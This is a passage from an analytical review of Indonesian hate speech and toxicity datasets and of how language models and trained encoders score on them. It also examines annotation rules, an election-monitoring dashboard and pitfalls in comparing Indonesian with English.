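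Each of 15,748 texts (55% of the dataset) had only one annotator, so its "correct" label is one person's opinion, and nobody can tell whether a second annotator would have agreed. Among the texts with more than one annotator, at least one person called about 4,700 toxic, but all of a text's annotators agreed that it was toxic in only 726 cases, fewer than one in six.

By majority vote, 2,156 texts in the dataset are toxic, and 773 of these are identity attacks. So at most about 36% of the toxic texts are hate speech, meaning abuse aimed at a protected group, unless annotators labeled some of it as threats or insults. The counts by type should be treated with caution, because IndoToxic2024 reports 2,837 threats and 1,061 identity attacks, while the most inclusive count in IndoDiscourse is roughly the reverse. The rows are probably swapped in one of the two papers.

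### The earlier Indonesian datasets

The dataset by Alfina, Mulia and colleagues (2017), *id hatespeech detection*, has 713 tweets, 260 of them hateful. It contains only tweets on which all the annotators agreed.

For *Multi-label Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection in Indonesian Twitter*, Ibrohim and Budi (2019) built a much larger set of 13,169 tweets. They combined earlier collections, including that of Alfina and colleagues, with tweets gathered between March and September 2018. They too held a focus group, but with the national police's cybercrime unit, and also consulted a linguist. Thirty native speakers from several religions and ethnic groups did the first round of labelling. The researchers excluded members of political parties, hoping to reduce bias.

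Three people labelled each tweet in that round, and a tweet stayed in the dataset only if all three agreed. This removed 5,208 of 16,500 tweets, nearly a third. The three best annotators then recorded each hateful tweet's target, category and severity. The severity scale follows police priorities. An insult to an individual is "weak" hate speech because the victim may choose not to report it, while incitement to open conflict is "strong".

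The dataset's hate speech label includes ordinary insults, which matters when the dataset is used to test a language model. Of the 5,561 tweets labelled as hate speech, 3,740 are in the category "other invective/slander", which by definition does not concern religion, ethnicity, disability, or gender and sexual orientation. A detector that flagged exactly the other 1,821 tweets would be perfect under a protected-group definition of hate speech, but on this dataset it would have a recall of 33% and a macro-F1 of 0.65. A model that did not distinguish hate speech from ordinary insults could easily score higher.

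### How the choices change a score

Searching by keyword saves annotators from reading thousands of harmless posts to find a few hateful ones, but the resulting test set contains only hate that uses the chosen words. The invented Indonesian post about keeping out people of "that religion" has none of the IndoToxic2024 keywords, so the search would have missed it. The list also has no term for Papuans. Measured recall is therefore probably better than recall on the platform. The measured false-alarm rate is probably higher than on the platform, because even the harmless texts in the test set mention minorities or contain words like "gila", which makes them easier to mistake for hate than posts on everyday topics. A random sample, such as HateDay's tweets from a single day, avoids both problems but needs far more labelling.

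Dropping disputed texts, which moderators still have to decide on, makes the test easier. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of unanimous tweets but only 60% of disputed ones, judged against the majority label. On a set like Ibrohim and Budi's, which excludes the 31.6% of tweets that annotators disagreed on, its accuracy would be 90%. With those tweets left in, it would be about 81%.

The rule for combining labels can change the share of toxic texts more than fourfold. These are the counts for the IndoDiscourse texts that more than one person labelled:

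| A text is toxic if | Toxic texts | Texts left out | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators say so (disputed texts dropped) | 726 | about 3,900 | 8% |
| More than half say so (ties dropped) | 1,467 | 1,839 | 14% |
| At least one says so | about 4,700 | none | 37% |

A model that flagged exactly the texts in the last row would be perfect under that rule, but nearly half of its flags would be false alarms under majority vote. Susanto and colleagues experimented with IndoBERTweet, an encoder pretrained on Indonesian tweets, and got a macro-F1 of 0.79 with majority labels and 0.72 when one annotator's flag was enough.

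For much of this dataset, "majority vote" also means unanimity. Two people labelled each of 7,907 texts, and the researchers drop ties, so both people had to agree. Only about 17% of all the texts had three or more annotators, enough for a majority to outvote a minority.

For its tests, the team sampled three non-toxic texts for every toxic one, which raised the share of toxic texts from 8% in the full dataset, by majority vote, to 25%. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.775 on this rebalanced test, with a recall of 75% and a precision of 61%. If its false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same on the full dataset, its precision would be about 30% and its macro-F1 about 0.66. The team also tested the model on a smaller selection in which about 8% of texts were toxic, judging by another model's scores, and measured a macro-F1 of 0.674.

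### Do annotators divide by religion and gender?

Susanto and colleagues argue that annotators' identities shape their labels. They tested this by training IndoBERTweet separately on the labels of Muslim and non-Muslim annotators. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Trained on labels by | Tested on non-Muslims' labels | Tested on Muslims' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Muslims | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Muslims | 0.628 | 0.660 |

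They conclude that a model does worse on the other group's labels than on those of the group it was trained on. This is true along each row, but a row compares two different test sets, and one may be easier. Each column uses a single test set, so it gives a fairer comparison. The model trained on Muslims' labels scores 0.063 higher than the other model on Muslims' labels, which fits their argument. However, it also scores 0.023 higher on non-Muslims' labels. If non-Muslims had a distinct view of hate speech that a model could learn, a model trained on their labels ought to predict those labels best.

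The comparison is also weak because the team assigned some texts by the annotator's religion or ethnicity. In the first main batch, half of each annotator's texts mentioned the annotator's own group (39% for the Shia and Ahmadiyya annotators, because fewer such texts existed). The two sets of labels therefore cover partly different texts, and a difference between the models may come from what the annotators read. The Muslim annotators may also have supplied more training labels.

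Familiarity with a topic may matter more than religion itself. The model trained on non-Muslims' labels did relatively poorly on texts about the Shia and Ahmadiyya but better on texts about LGBTQ+ people and Chinese Indonesians. This fits the idea that people label more consistently when they know the group, though the uneven assignment of texts also affects this result.

Men labelled 19.3% of their texts as toxic and women 13%, a statistically significant difference, but there were only six men, so one or two strict ones could have produced it. The test cannot rule this out because it treats thousands of labels as independent observations. If gender divided the annotators, agreement between men and women should be lower than agreement within either group, but AC1 was 0.58 between men and women, 0.61 among women and 0.54 among men. The researchers note that most of their comparisons of this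 kind came out contrary to expectation.

Disagreement between groups can look sharper on a single text. All three Christian annotators labelled a post about Christians driven out and killed in Gaza as hate speech, and none of the ten others did. If three of 13 people flag a text at random, the chance that they are exactly the three Christians is 1 in 286, so the groups could well have read this post differently. However, the researchers found it by searching for divisive texts across many demographic categories, which will also turn up some splits that are due to chance. The post, with its 13 labels, probably also comes from the practice rounds, because these used 449 texts and exactly 449 texts in IndoDiscourse have more than ten labels. In that case, some of the annotators may not yet have understood the codebook in the same way.

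In the later paper, Susanto and colleagues call disability the most polarizing identity in Indonesia, with an agreement gap of 0.37 for toxicity. The gap is the AC1 among disabled annotators (0.77) minus the AC1 among the others (0.40). The three disabled annotators therefore agreed with each other unusually often, but they may also have agreed with everyone else. The gaps for religion (0.11) and gender (0.04) have the same limitation.

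Annotators clearly disagree a lot, but there is little evidence that they divide by religion or gender. Settling the question would require many more annotators from each group, all labelling the same texts.

### One language, several countries

English test sets have a different representation problem. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 available hate speech datasets in eight languages. Of these, 29 were in English and three in Indonesian, and the researchers could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets they had identified. They also used location tags and user profiles to work out where the people who posted the English, Arabic and Spanish tweets lived.

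Most of the English tweets came from the United States and the United Kingdom, far more than those countries' share of English speakers, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented. Jordan dominated the Arabic datasets, and Chile and Spain the Spanish ones. The Arabic and Spanish skew was largely deliberate, because researchers chose to study a particular country. Researchers who built the English datasets almost never mentioned one. The exact English shares are uncertain because they are based on the 8% of posts whose authors the team could locate.

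The same word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. Annotators from other countries may not know the difference. None of the English datasets reported both where its posts came from and where its annotators came from. In one, 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela. When a study finds that a model does better in English than in Indonesian, "English" therefore mostly means American and British English, and the model might do much worse on English posts from Lagos.

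Tonneau and colleagues did not measure this skew for Indonesian. Since most Indonesian speakers live in one country, differences between regions and platforms are the more likely concern. Ten of the 29 IndoDiscourse annotators live in Greater Jakarta, and 85% of the texts collected for it came from X. The choice of platform also changes how much toxicity a dataset contains. Annotators labeled 13% of the Facebook posts toxic by majority vote, but only 3% of the Instagram posts.

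### Old test sets in the training data

Models may have seen public test sets in training, and the older Indonesian ones have been online for years. The file that Alfina and colleagues published in 2017 has one column for the label and one for the tweet, so any training collection that included the file would also have included the answers. Ibrohim and Budi also released their dataset publicly, and the page *id_multilabel_hs* provides code for loading it. Their dataset reuses tweets from the 2017 one, so a model that saw the 2017 file in training could score higher on both.

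The fact that a test set is public shows only that a model could have trained on it. Native speakers could check this better by labelling similar posts written after the model's training data ends and seeing whether the model's score drops, though some of the drop could come from new slang or new targets. The original test of GPT-3.5-turbo on IndoToxic2024 avoided this problem because the model's training data ended before the posts were written. Developers of later models have been able to download the dataset since 2024.

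## How accurately do language models label Indonesian posts?

In 2025, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.776 on Indonesian posts with zero-shot prompting, slightly below the 0.791 of a small encoder trained on posts from the same dataset. Older and smaller models have done much worse, and a few scored little or no better than a baseline that ignores the text. Nearly all of these scores measure toxicity detection, so they show only indirectly how well the models detect hate speech.

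### First tests, on older tweets

*BHASA* (2023), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label 1,000 tweets from Ibrohim and Budi's dataset as "clean", "abusive" or "hate". The prompt defined hate as directly harassing or abusing "a specific object" and did not mention protected groups. This definition suits the dataset, which counts ordinary insults as hate speech. The paper tested both the original prompt and an Indonesian translation by native speakers.

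With the English prompt, GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.54 and GPT-4 had 0.58. With the Indonesian prompt, GPT-3.5 fell to 0.49 and GPT-4 rose to 0.64. These results are poor, but random guessing among three labels would score at most about 0.33, so they are further above chance than the same scores would be with two labels.

*BHASA* suggests that GPT-4 may read the tweets in a more local way when prompted in Indonesian and in a more Anglophone way when prompted in English. The translated definitions may also have fit the labels better by chance. GPT-4 gained even more from a Thai prompt on Thai posts (0.62 to 0.71), but nothing from a Vietnamese prompt on Vietnamese posts. When GPT-4 judged whether Indonesian texts were positive or negative, the Indonesian prompt lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.74. Writing the prompt in Indonesian is therefore worth trying, but it does not reliably improve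 results.

### GPT-3.5 on IndoToxic2024

The first scores on IndoToxic2024 come from Susanto and colleagues and from the same team's companion paper, *Monitoring Hate Speech in Indonesia* (Wijanarko, Susanto and colleagues, 2024). The team gave the language models the short English prompt that allows only 0 or 1 as an answer.

| Model | What it had to go on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| IndoBERTweet | Training on labelled posts from the dataset | 0.718 |
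| GPT-3.5-turbo | The prompt alone | 0.627 |
| SeaLLM-7B-v2.5 | The prompt alone | 0.517 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | The prompt and 15 labelled examples | 0.429 |

For the encoder, the team cut the data to 6,807 toxic and 20,421 non-toxic entries, a ratio of one to three. The other scores appear to come from the same selection. At that ratio, labeling entries by coin toss would score 0.467. SeaLLM, a regional model with extra training on Southeast Asian languages, scored only slightly higher, and the team dropped it from further experiments.

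GPT-3.5 was clearly better than chance, and its score probably understates what it could do. The prompt asked whether each text was hate speech, but the labels record toxicity. If a post swears at a politician without mentioning any protected group, a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong because the post is labeled toxic. The dataset also keeps every annotator's label as a separate entry, so the same text can appear once as toxic and once as harmless, and a model that sees only the text must get one of them wrong. These conflicting labels affect the encoder too, but the mismatch between prompt and labels does not, because the encoder learned the annotators' criteria from the labels.

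### Why IndoBERTweet also has a score of 0.78

Both papers also give IndoBERTweet a score of 0.78, which is easy to mistake for its result on IndoToxic2024. For the version with this score, Susanto and colleagues used 34,914 texts, only 5,352 of them from IndoToxic2024. Another 28,237 came from a private collection belonging to CSIS, a think tank in Jakarta. GPT-3.5 wrote the remaining 1,325, all of them hateful, and the team used these only for training. If they tested on a mixture of IndoToxic2024 and CSIS texts, as seems likely, more than four fifths of the test texts were from CSIS.

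The 0.78 may also be the F1 for the hateful class alone, although both papers call it a macro-F1. Susanto and colleagues report a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.89 for the same model. If the precision and recall are for the hateful class, they give an F1 of 0.78 for that class. With a quarter of the texts hateful, they also give the reported accuracy, but a macro-F1 of about 0.85. The figures for identity attacks, insults and incitement fit the same interpretation. The fair comparison with GPT-3.5 is therefore 0.718, from a model trained only on IndoToxic2024.

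### How 15 examples made GPT-3.5 worse

GPT-3.5's macro-F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.429 when Wijanarko and colleagues added labelled examples to the prompt, even though the examples showed the model what the annotators counted as hateful. Eight examples were hateful, covering the seven groups the researchers were monitoring and Rohingya refugees, and seven were harmless. They suggest that the longer prompt was too complex for the model, especially in a language other than English.

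GPT-3.5's macro-F1 of 0.429 is exactly what a model would score by always answering "not hateful" when a quarter of the entries are toxic. Another mixture of errors could have produced the same score, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-3.5 labelled almost everything "not hateful", or that its replies were unreadable and the program counted them as "not hateful". Neither paper gives the precision and recall that would settle this.

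This reading fits the team's explanation, because a model overloaded by a long prompt may well default to one answer. But it makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 simply copied the mix of labels in its examples. More than half of those examples were hateful, so copying the mix would have led it to flag too many posts.

Adding examples to the prompt hurt later models less. When Susanto and colleagues included two examples in the prompt on part of IndoDiscourse, GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 0.674 to 0.651, and the score of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 0.511 to 0.483. Two weaker models improved. SeaLLM rose from 0.384 to 0.454, and Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, rose from 0.536 to 0.607. Each experiment used only one choice of examples, which is too few to show that examples are harmful in Indonesian, but they clearly do not always help.

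### The election dashboard

On 12 February 2024, two days before the presidential election, Monash University Indonesia and the Alliance of Independent Journalists launched a public dashboard of online hate speech. The dashboard used the team's IndoBERTweet detector, in the version that scored 0.78, because the encoder had outperformed GPT-3.5.

Wijanarko and colleagues collected posts that mentioned the monitored groups, using the same kind of keyword search as for the dataset. By late March 2024 they had 1.45 million texts. IndoBERTweet labelled each one as hateful or not, and other versions of the model identified the type of abuse and whether the text concerned the election. Visitors could follow the results by date, platform and target.

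In September 2023, the detector flagged 7.5% of the texts. In November, after the Israel-Hamas war began, it flagged 20.2%, and two thirds of those flags were for hate against Jews. During two of the presidential debates, Chinese Indonesians briefly became the main target of election-related hate.

The share of texts that a detector flags is not the share that are hateful, because some flags are false alarms and some hateful texts go unflagged. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this:

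Hateful share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

IndoBERTweet's reported precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 6.4%. If the dashboard had the same rate, the September figure of 7.5% would correspond to only about 1.6% hateful texts, because most of the flags would be false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would correspond to about 6%. The November figure depends much less on the false-alarm rate and corresponds to between 20% and 24% hateful texts at either rate. The dashboard was therefore better at showing a large rise than at measuring the usual level.

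Even the rise is hard to interpret, because a post that curses the Israeli government is toxic but does not necessarily attack Jews. The search terms included "israel" and "zionis", and the team lists "setanyahu", a play on Netanyahu's name, as typical of hate against Jews. The example posts that annotators labelled toxic in IndoDiscourse include one that in effect calls Israel a dog. A detector trained on such labels will count some anger at a state as hatred of a religious or ethnic group, and there was presumably far more of that anger in November.

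The widely repeated claim that Indonesian hate speech increased tenfold is even weaker. Susanto and colleagues compare the dashboard's overall rate of 13.8% with the 1.35% that CSIS found in earlier monitoring, but the two projects evidently measured different things. If the dashboard's detector has a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, it would flag more than 1.35% of posts even if none were hateful.

Indonesia's election supervisor, Bawaslu, had people read posts to monitor hate speech during the presidential campaign. After seeing the dashboard, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Monash University Indonesia. During the regional elections later in 2024, the two planned to monitor places with a history of hate speech or related violence. The dashboard's results also led to talks with Meta.

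Incitement is probably the most urgent kind of hate speech for an election supervisor, and the encoder was worst at detecting it. Its recall for incitement to violence was 0.52 and its precision 0.55, so it missed nearly half of the incitement in the test data, and nearly half of its incitement flags were wrong. Wijanarko and colleagues warn that they tested the detector only on texts that contained their keywords, not on ordinary posts.

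### GPT-4o nearly catches up

Wijanarko and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, might reduce the encoder's lead. The team's tests on IndoDiscourse, published in 2025, confirmed that it did. Susanto and colleagues asked each language model in English whether an Indonesian text was toxic, allowing only the answers "toxic" and "not toxic". They again used three non-toxic texts for every toxic one. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

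| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoBERTweet | Trained encoder | 0.69 | 0.68 | 10% | 0.791 |
| NusaBERT | Trained encoder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 9% | 0.779 |
| Multi-e5 | Trained encoder | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10% | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.65 | 0.69 | 12% | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 0.61 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 0.41 | 0.89 | 44% | 0.631 |
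| SeaLLM 7B | Prompted | 0.31 | 0.78 | 58% | 0.505 |
| Aya 23 8B | Prompted | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.429 |

GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini have almost the same macro-F1, but GPT-4o-mini detects more toxic texts and wrongly flags more non-toxic ones. Both models score close to IndoBERTweet. GPT-4o's macro-F1 is only 0.015 lower than IndoBERTweet's, which varied across parts of the data with a standard deviation of 0.011.

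The small open models did badly in opposite ways. Llama flagged 55% of the texts, more than twice as many as were toxic. Its recall was high, at 0.89, but on the full dataset, where about 8% of texts are toxic, only about 15% of its flags would be correct. IndoBERTweet would also do poorly there, with about 37% of its flags correct.

Aya 23 labelled every text harmless. This gave it an accuracy of 75%, higher than Llama's 65%, although it detected no harmful texts. Its macro-F1 was 0.429, the same as GPT-3.5's with 15 examples, which supports the idea that GPT-3.5 had stopped flagging posts. In the team's smaller test, Aya did flag a few texts, even without examples.

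Adding a definition of toxicity to the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's performance. Susanto and colleagues report that it raised macro-F1 from 0.775 to 0.779, although the F1 scores they list for the two classes average 0.770. By contrast, adding a definition of polarization raised the model's score on polarizing texts from 0.54 to 0.65. GPT-4o-mini seems to identify toxicity reasonably well without a definition, but polarization much less well.

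These scores don't measure how well a model separates hate speech from other toxicity. A detector that flagged every identity attack and nothing else would have a macro-F1 of about 0.72 here, well below GPT-4o's.

### How much of the improvement is real?

It is tempting to subtract GPT-3.5's 0.627 from GPT-4o-mini's 0.775 and conclude that language models improved by 0.148 in about a year. The two test sets have the same ratio of toxic to harmless entries and come from the same team, but they differ in other ways:

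| | IndoToxic2024 | IndoDiscourse |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the model | Is it hate speech? | Is it toxic? |
| Permitted answers | 1 or 0 | "toxic" or "not toxic" |
| Correct label | Each annotator's own | The majority's |
| Texts on which annotators split evenly | Kept | Dropped |
| Annotators | 19 | 29 |

Most of these differences should make IndoDiscourse easier, because the question fits the labels better and the most disputed texts are gone. The team trained and tested the same encoder, IndoBERTweet, on both datasets, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Its score rose from 0.718 on the other dataset to 0.791 on IndoDiscourse, about half the apparent gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini.

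The language models' gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Cleaner labels help the encoder in both training and testing, so they may not account for half of the gain. SeaLLM, which was only prompted, scored about the same on both datasets. Comparing each language model with the encoder on the same data is safer. GPT-3.5 was 0.091 behind IndoBERTweet on IndoToxic2024, and GPT-4o-mini was 0.016 behind on IndoDiscourse.

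It is also unclear how much further the score can rise. Three encoders and two versions of GPT-4o all scored between 0.775 and 0.791. They may have reached the limit set by the labels, more than half of which are one person's judgement. If so, a much stronger model could get a similar score, and researchers would need better labels to see the difference.

### Newer models and regional leaderboards

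By late 2026, GPT-4o is more than two years old, and there are far more capable models. Leaderboards could in principle show how these do in Indonesian. The most relevant one belongs to the successor of BHASA, which Yosephine Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) describe in *SEA-HELM*. (She is not the Susanto who led the work on IndoToxic2024.)

*SEA-HELM* tests toxicity detection on Ibrohim and Budi's tweets again, with only Indonesian prompts. A reply counts as no answer unless the model writes "Jawaban" (answer) before its label, so a low score can be due to formatting. The researchers rescale each result so that random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Rescaled scores are therefore lower than raw ones and not directly comparable with macro-F1 scores.

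In the overall Indonesian scores from February 2025, GPT-4o ranked first with 74.5, followed by the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 72.1. SEA-LION is a family of models from Singapore, made by training existing models further on Southeast Asian languages. Its 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, scored 71.1. The extra training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 53.4 to 60.6. Another regional model, the third version of SeaLLM, scored only 47.9.

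These overall scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect toxicity, because toxicity detection is only one of the seven abilities they average. The others include translation, reasoning and conversation, and SEA-LION's gain of 7.2 points over Llama could have come entirely from them. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tests hate speech detection in SEA-LION and SeaLLM more directly, but it uses functional tests instead of real posts.

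Two studies from 2026 cover harmful content across Southeast Asia. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2026), which has 21,640 samples in eight languages, even leading language models and specialised safety filters had difficulty with harms specific to the region. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that filters trained on region-specific data generated by AI agents detect such content better than existing filters do. Both results suggest that local knowledge is still a weakness. They are weaker evidence about Indonesian hate speech, because "harmful content" also includes misinformation and dangerous requests, and results for individual languages can differ greatly from a regional average.

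### Javanese, Sundanese and mixed posts

A score for Indonesian may not hold for posts that mix in Javanese, Sundanese or another regional language. Wijanarko and colleagues say that their dashboard is accurate only for Indonesian and that they did not study mixed posts in depth. They hoped that IndoBERTweet would handle mixed posts because its developers had pretrained it on informal tweets, but Javanese is a separate language, not informal Indonesian. This limitation matters more in regional elections, where local languages are likely to be more common than in a national campaign.

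On IndoDiscourse, NusaBERT, an Indonesian encoder extended to regional languages, scored 0.779, slightly lower than IndoBERTweet. Regional words may be too rare in the dataset to affect the score, or IndoBERTweet's training on tweets may offset NusaBERT's advantage with those words. Determining which would require separate scores for mixed and purely Indonesian posts.

*IndoSafety*, by Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, covers Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau as well as formal and colloquial Indonesian, but it tests whether a model's own replies are safe, which is a different ability from labelling posts. A model may refuse to write an insult in Javanese because the request is obviously hostile, and still not recognise the same insult in somebody else's post.

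Labelling some posts also requires knowledge of regional identities, even though every word is Indonesian. One post that annotators labelled toxic expands "ODGJ", the usual abbreviation for a person with a mental disorder, as "Orang Dengan Gen Jawa", a person with Javanese genes. The new phrase is harmless when read literally, so a model can detect that the joke insults both Javanese people and people with mental disorders only if it uses the abbreviation's normal meaning.

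## How large is the gap with English?

In the best-matched tests, the gap ranges from almost nothing between randomly drawn Indonesian and English tweets to about 40 percentage points of accuracy between three Ethiopian languages and English. The scores usually compared for ChatGPT, a macro-F1 of 0.73 in English and 0.63 in Indonesian, do not measure a gap between languages.

### Why 0.73 and 0.63 are not comparable

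Wijanarko and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's score of 0.63 on IndoToxic2024 with its score of 0.73 on English posts. The English score comes from *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, in which Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 4,600 posts from four datasets.

The 0.73 is the F1 of the hateful class alone (precision 0.74, recall 0.72), not a macro-F1. Since 1,988 of the posts were hateful, the macro-F1 works out at about 0.76. Correcting this mistake widens the apparent gap, but several other differences between the tests make Indonesian look harder than it is.

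Hateful posts made up 43% of the English test and 25% of the Indonesian one. If only a quarter of the English posts had been hateful and GPT-3.5 had made errors at the same rates, its F1 on the hateful class would have been 0.63 instead of 0.73. The Indonesian score is also 0.63, but it is a macro-F1, so it should be compared with the English macro-F1. That measure is less sensitive to class balance and would have fallen only from 0.76 to 0.74, so class balance explains a small part of the difference between the languages.

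The labels probably explain more of the gap. Guo and colleagues left out HateXplain posts labelled offensive but not hateful, and the counter-speech in another dataset, so the English test lacked many of the posts that are easiest to confuse with hate speech. The Indonesian test kept such posts and used toxicity labels to score the model's answers about hate speech.

English scores also vary widely from one dataset to another. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on the four English datasets and a Chinese one, all with the same short question, "Do you think this comment is hate speech?"

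| Dataset | Subject | Hateful posts | Precision | Recall | F1, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Several groups | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| COVID-HATE | Anti-Asian hate | 500 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CallMeSexist | Sexism | 429 of 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| USElectionHate | Political opponents | 59 of 600 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| SWSR (Chinese) | Sexism | 500 of 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

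The range within English is 0.49, about five times the supposed gap with Indonesian. Someone who compared Indonesian with the election tweets would conclude that GPT-3.5 was better at Indonesian.

The Chinese posts are about sexism, and the model did no better on English posts about sexism, missing about two thirds of the sexist posts in both languages. This weakens the conclusion Guo and colleagues draw from the Chinese result, that language models underperform outside English. The contrast looks starker when the prompt includes worked examples of reasoning, with the model scoring 0.87 on the English HateXplain test and 0.34 in Chinese. But those examples came from HateXplain, so they suited the English test far better than the Chinese one.

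Other pairs of scores have the same weakness. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.87 in English and 0.81 in Urdu. But these scores come from different models, because GPT-3.5 did best in English and Qwen 2.5 did best in Urdu, and a change of dataset can easily produce a difference of 0.06.

### What a fair comparison needs

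A fair comparison uses the same model and prompt in both languages, and annotators who follow the same guidelines. Without shared guidelines, an insult to a politician may be labeled as hate in one language but not in the other, and a model that gives the same answer in both will be marked wrong in one.

Researchers must also collect the posts in the same way. A keyword search in Indonesian and a random sample in English would produce sets of very different difficulty. The share of hateful posts should match too, but it rarely will in random samples from two languages. Researchers can trim both sets to the same share, or they can report recall and the false-alarm rate, which don't depend on it.

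Datasets that meet all these conditions still differ in content. Indonesians and Americans attack different groups in different ways, so one set may contain more open slurs and the other more allusions. This difference is part of the gap a moderator faces, but it does not reflect how well the model reads each language. Researchers can isolate the effect of language by translating the same sentences. However, translations tend to keep the kinds of hate found in the original country, and success on such tidy sentences often does not carry over to real posts.

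Few datasets meet even the basic conditions. An audit by Mustafa and Wu, published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026), found systematic gaps in how multilingual safety benchmarks cover low-resource languages. Three hate speech projects come closest to meeting the conditions, but each falls short in a different way.

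### One day on Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples from nearly all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. It includes 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. For each sample, a team of three people labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. All the teams followed the same guidelines, and each practised until agreement among its members reached a set threshold.

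The guidelines count attacks on people for their politics, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, although most definitions of a protected group would not include political groups. Political hate makes up as much as 66% of the total in German and is also common in English and Indonesian.

Hate speech was rare everywhere, averaging 0.7% of tweets. It made up 0.3% of Indonesian tweets (about 60) and 0.4% of English tweets (about 80).

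The researchers tested two prompted language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters. In the English prompt, they asked for the label "hateful" or "non-hateful" and gave no definition. The other systems were trained classifiers, namely public models from Hugging Face and the widely used toxicity-scoring service Perspective. The researchers used Perspective's score for identity attacks.

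They compared the systems by average precision. A system gives every tweet a score, and the researchers rank the tweets from most to least hateful. They then move a threshold down the ranking and calculate precision and recall at each step:

Average precision = sum over all steps of (recall at this step − recall at the previous step) × precision at this step

A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the base rate, which is 0.3% in Indonesian. For the language models, the score was the share of three runs in which the model answered "hateful". This allows only four scores, so the ranking is coarse, which probably puts these models at a disadvantage against the classifiers. The coarseness does not favour one language over another.

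| Sample | Hateful tweets | Llama 3.1 (prompted) | Aya 23 (prompted) | Best public classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| German | 1.0% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| India | 1.7% | 13.4 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 30.9 | 8.6 |
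| Kenya | 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.8 | – | 9.1 |

Perspective did as well in Indonesian as in English, though the 95% confidence intervals are about ±6 points for Indonesian and ±3.5 for English, so there could still be a moderate gap in either direction. Both prompted models, Llama and Aya, scored higher in English, but average precision rises with the base rate even if a model's error rates stay the same. Dividing each score by the base rate roughly corrects for this, and gives Llama about 12 in English and 8 in Indonesian, and Aya about 9 in both. Because each sample has so few hateful tweets, these results are weak evidence of any gap.

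Tonneau and colleagues emphasise a divide between European languages, where the best system averages 23.1%, and non-European languages, where it averages 9.3%. English is in the European group, but its best score is 10.1%, compared with 37.7% in French and 34.1% in Spanish. This is also lower than the best scores in Indonesian (11.1%) and Arabic (10.2%). The divide therefore does not reflect an advantage for English, even though English has by far the most labelled data.

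The same study shows that ordinary test sets can make comparisons between languages misleading. On existing research datasets, Llama's average precision was 62.8% in Indonesian and 38.8% in English. The Indonesian score is probably higher because a larger share of the posts in those datasets is labelled hateful, not because Llama detects hate better in Indonesian. The share is larger partly because the Indonesian labels include ordinary insults.

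Average precision combines missed hate and false alarms into one number, but the researchers also plotted precision against recall for the best system in each sample. That system was always a trained classifier, so the curves do not show how well prompting works. None of these classifiers had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold in any language or country. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. At the average base rate, between 72% and 86% of the tweets they reviewed would be false alarms. To find more than 80% of the hate, they would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets.

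Many of the false alarms were insults and swearing that did not attack anyone's identity. In the English sample, such tweets outnumbered hateful ones even at the top of the ranking. English speakers on Twitter swear often enough to cause errors in a detector trained on a great deal of English.

### Comments on Ethiopian public figures

*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports a much larger gap. The researchers collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse. The comments were in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna (also spelt Tigrinya), English, and English mixed with one of the other three. For each of these five categories, the test set had 500 comments that experts had labelled hateful and 500 they had labelled harmless.

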